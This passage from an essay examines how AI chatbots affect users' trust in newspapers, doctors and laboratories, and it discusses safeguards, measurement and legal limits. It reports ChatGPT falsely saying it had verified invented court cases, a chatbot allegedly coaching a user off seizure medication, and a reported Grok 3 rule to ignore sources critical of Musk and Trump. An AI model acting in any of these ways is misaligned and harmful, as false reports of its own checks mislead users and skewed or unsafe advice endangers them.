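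Loi rejects the simple remedy of ignoring sources altogether when a reader can't check the claim directly. A conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax may be giving something up, which can be a reason to believe it. He wants models to consider sources openly, apply the same standards to every side, and judge separately whether the source really made the argument, whether it is credible, and whether the argument is good. A developer could test whether the standards are the same by swapping names. If a model discounts a newspaper's opinion because the owner has an interest, it should discount an opinion from its own maker for the same reason. The Grok instruction singles out the media and X users and doesn't require this consistency.

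### Evidence, outside checks and measurement

When a chatbot criticises a source, it could state its evidence, say where the user can look it up, and mention important facts on the other side. If it said "The water company pays the laboratory", it would also cite the contract, the law that requires the company to pay for tests, and the university's repeat tests. This would make vague accusations harder to pass off as knowledge. A chatbot could still choose its facts to mislead, and no experiment seems to have tested this safeguard.

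Pointing users to a check outside the conversation is a better protection, provided that the check doesn't rely on the chatbot. Magnus describes two lawyers whom a judge fined for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases. Referring the lawyer to the court library would have been more useful. Some people will ignore such advice, as some Claude users did when Claude recommended family or therapy, so a company can't assume that giving the advice is enough.

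Companies could also measure how their chatbots affect users' trust in other sources. Most persuasion experiments measure whether people changed their minds about a claim, and a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked the conversation. A company could ask users to rate their trust in some sources with good records and some with poor ones, before and after three months of using its chatbot. If users rated only the poor sources, a drop in trust could mean either better judgment or general suspicion. Tests of misinformation warnings need true headlines as well as false ones for the same reason.

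The test needs a comparison group without the chatbot, because a scandal in the news could also lower trust. It should also check whether users still change their minds when a good source contradicts the chatbot, since people may say they trust their doctor but not tell him what they are taking.

### Legal limits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

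A chatbot that talked a patient out of telling her doctor about a dangerous change in medication could meet the condition about harm. The phrase "purposefully manipulative" less clearly describes a chatbot that learned to agree during training. The ban would be even harder to apply to a slow loss of trust in newspapers, because a change of opinion isn't yet a decision, and the loss may never cause any one person significant harm.

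American lawsuits also depend largely on serious injury, so someone who has only stopped trusting her local laboratory would probably have no grounds to sue. The Wan family's lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a limit users can't override, but give less force to guidance on medical advice. If a court accepts that argument, companies may set firmer limits on advice about prescriptions. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that eight states have filed their own suits over alleged harm to users.

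### Protecting institutions from fair criticism

A company worried about these lawsuits could train its chatbot never to criticize a doctor, a laboratory or a newspaper, but users would then lose warnings they need. If a bank record shows that the water company bribed the laboratory, the listener has good reason to discount the laboratory's report that the water is safe. If the chatbot has access to that record but doesn't mention it, she will keep trusting the report and drinking water that is probably unsafe.

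Chatbot operators can have their own reasons to protect particular people. VentureBeat reported on a user's screenshots in which Grok 3's instructions included the rule "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". If the screenshots are accurate, the rule would shield two powerful men by excluding sources that criticize them. The chatbot could discredit those sources this way without insulting them, so a safeguard that checked only for insults in its answers would miss the rule.

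A chatbot that must give evidence when it criticizes a source should therefore also give evidence when it vouches for one. "Accredited laboratories are reliable" is a claim about a source, and a user who asks about a particular laboratory deserves to know whether anyone has checked it. Reassurance about relatives needs evidence too. Some people in the Claude study were describing domestic violence, and a chatbot that answered every complaint about a relative with advice to trust that relative would send them back to the person who was hurting them.
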